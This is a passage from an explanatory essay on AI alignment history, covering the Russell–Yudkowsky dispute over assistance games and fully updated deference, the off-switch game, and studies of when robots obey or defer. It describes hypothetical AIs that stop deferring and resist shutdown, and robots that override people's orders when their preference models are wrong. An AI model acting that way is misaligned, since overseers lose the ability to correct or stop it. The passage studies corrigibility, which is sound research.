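Scott Alexander explained the dispute for general readers in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), and published comments from both Russell and Yudkowsky. In his example, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, they point out that they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them, learns that the answer is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about human preferences, but only about a part that hardly mattered.

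Russell replied that this AI is completely certain of something false. Its designers would have had to give it a prior that assigns zero probability to every preference except wanting paperclips in one of three colours. With a broader prior, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and gradually converge on what people want. He added that even if the prior excluded the exact truth, it might include something only 0.1% different. People would then get at least 99.9% of the value available to them, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

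Russell also questioned the AI's option of resisting shutdown while it observes people. He asked what the problem is if continuing to observe is certain to be harmless. If it might cause harm, for example because the AI is blocking a railway line, the AI has a reason to find out whether people object. In effect, he treats "carry on observing" as another action that the robot in the off-switch game should propose to the human.

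Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, once it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering. He thought that under any learning rule people currently know how to state, the AI's average estimate of human values would still be far from the real ones at that point, and that maximizing this estimate would destroy everything people care about.

Russell also rejected the complaint that assistance games only replace the problem of specifying values with the problem of specifying how to learn them. He argued that this is real progress, since someone who can't calculate the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write down a correct algorithm for it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that nobody could stop an AI built with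 an imperfect rule, and that there would be no need to stop it if the rule were perfect.

Alexander concluded that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if this can happen, and Russell's works otherwise. This seems right. The mathematics of assistance games doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on which priors people will be able to write. With his figure of 99.9%, Russell assumes that the designers come very close to the right prior. Yudkowsky predicts disaster on the assumption that they miss it by a lot, but he offers no calculation to show that they must.

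According to the Alignment Forum post *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, almost none of the alignment researchers its author knew thought utility uncertainty was a promising approach, and the reason they gave most often was fully updated deference. The author thought they were giving this objection too much weight, but allowed that the approach might have other problems that can't be solved.

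### Missing features

In 2017, the same year as Yudkowsky's essay, the Berkeley group studied one way a model can be wrong that can't be corrected. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that decides whether to follow a person's orders. Hadfield-Menell later described this project to Filan.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that an optimal robot will always obey a person only if that person is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot becomes less obedient as it learns the person's preferences, until it follows an order only when the order is the best choice available. If the robot's model is correct, this benefits the person, because the robot ends up disregarding only mistaken orders. The person's errors slow the robot's learning, but the more errors the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by ignoring them.

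The result changes when the robot's model leaves something out. Suppose Robbie assumes that a hotel room's value to Harriet is its price multiplied by some weight. She can choose a room at $50, $100 or $150. The $50 room is best if she likes low prices and the $150 room is best if she likes high ones, so no weight makes the $100 room her single best choice. Harriet orders the $100 room because it is near the station. Robbie can't represent that reason, so it treats the order as a mistake and books a different room.

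In the simulations, a robot whose model was missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, because it could explain more of the orders, and it still eventually did as well as it could have with the correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

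They also found a way for the robot to detect that its model is inadequate. The robot ignores its prior and uses the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, so it will follow a first order whenever any preferences it can represent would justify that order. During a trial period of ten orders, the robot obeys every time but checks whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first. If it would have refused too many, it concludes that its model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

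This test is a modest version of what Yudkowsky wanted in 2001, an AI that can suspect a fault in its own construction. But Milli and colleagues' robot responds to a suspected fault by falling back on simple obedience, because its designers added a rule requiring it, whereas Yudkowsky had rejected a separate goal of letting programmers make changes. The test also detects only the kinds of error that show up in the first few orders. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that many failures of AI systems, in theory and in practice, come from missing features, and that finding the right ones is a large part of choosing a prior.

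Benavoli and colleagues later tested what happens when a robot keeps no record of its uncertainty. They simulated 1,000 cases in which a person sent the robot 30 imperfect comparisons between options. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and the choice among three methods of representing it made little difference.

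They also looked at the case where the human loses some utility by sending a message. A robot with no uncertainty will then never defer, even to a perfectly rational human, because asking loses utility and the answer can't change its decision. An uncertain robot will defer only if it expects to gain more than that loss.

Benavoli and colleagues count any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. This is a strong interpretation, since a robot that acts without asking may leave the switch working. More importantly, they assume that the human and the robot both know the correct prior. They think this assumption is unlikely to hold in real applications and leave the effect of a different prior for future work, so their result can't settle the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky about what happens when the prior is wrong.

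### Yudkowsky as a critic of his own idea

Yudkowsky attacked a proposal very similar to his own, external reference semantics, and his objection applies to both. Shutdown is a particularly hard case for external reference semantics because the AI has an incentive to keep receiving evidence, which it can't do once it is switched off.

Yudkowsky had never claimed that uncertainty was enough. In *Creating Friendly AI* he called probabilistic supergoals "fundamentally incomplete" and unsafe without the rest of his design, which was supposed to let the AI discover mistakes in its whole way of thinking about goals. In his later essay he similarly looks for an AI that can believe its own reasoning is flawed.

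Between 2001 and 2017, Yudkowsky changed his mind about where the learning would lead. In 2001 he hoped the programmers' influence would shrink to a single decision, whether the AI would be Friendly at all, and that any team that chose Friendliness would then get the same result. He would have considered an AI that finished learning and stopped deferring a success. By 2017 he thought nobody knew how to write a learning rule that would reliably arrive at human values, so people still needed to be able to stop the machine. In this respect, Russell's hope that a broad prior will bring the AI close enough is closer to Yudkowsky's 2001 position than Yudkowsky's later view is.

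The shared weakness confirms that the two designs have the same basic structure, but it is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The weakness follows from maximizing expected utility under uncertainty, so an independently invented version would have it too. The Berkeley group also noticed part of the problem themselves, in the conclusion of the off-switch paper.

Yudkowsky's criticism also doesn't show that he regarded the idea as somebody else's. The essay discusses moral uncertainty as a general approach, and according to a note, the problem first came up during work on an alternative to utility indifference, the method in the 2015 shutdown paper. In the exchange Astral Codex Ten published, neither he nor Russell mentions *Creating Friendly AI*. They were arguing about whether assistance games would work, and Yudkowsky had little reason to claim credit for a proposal he expected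 to fail.
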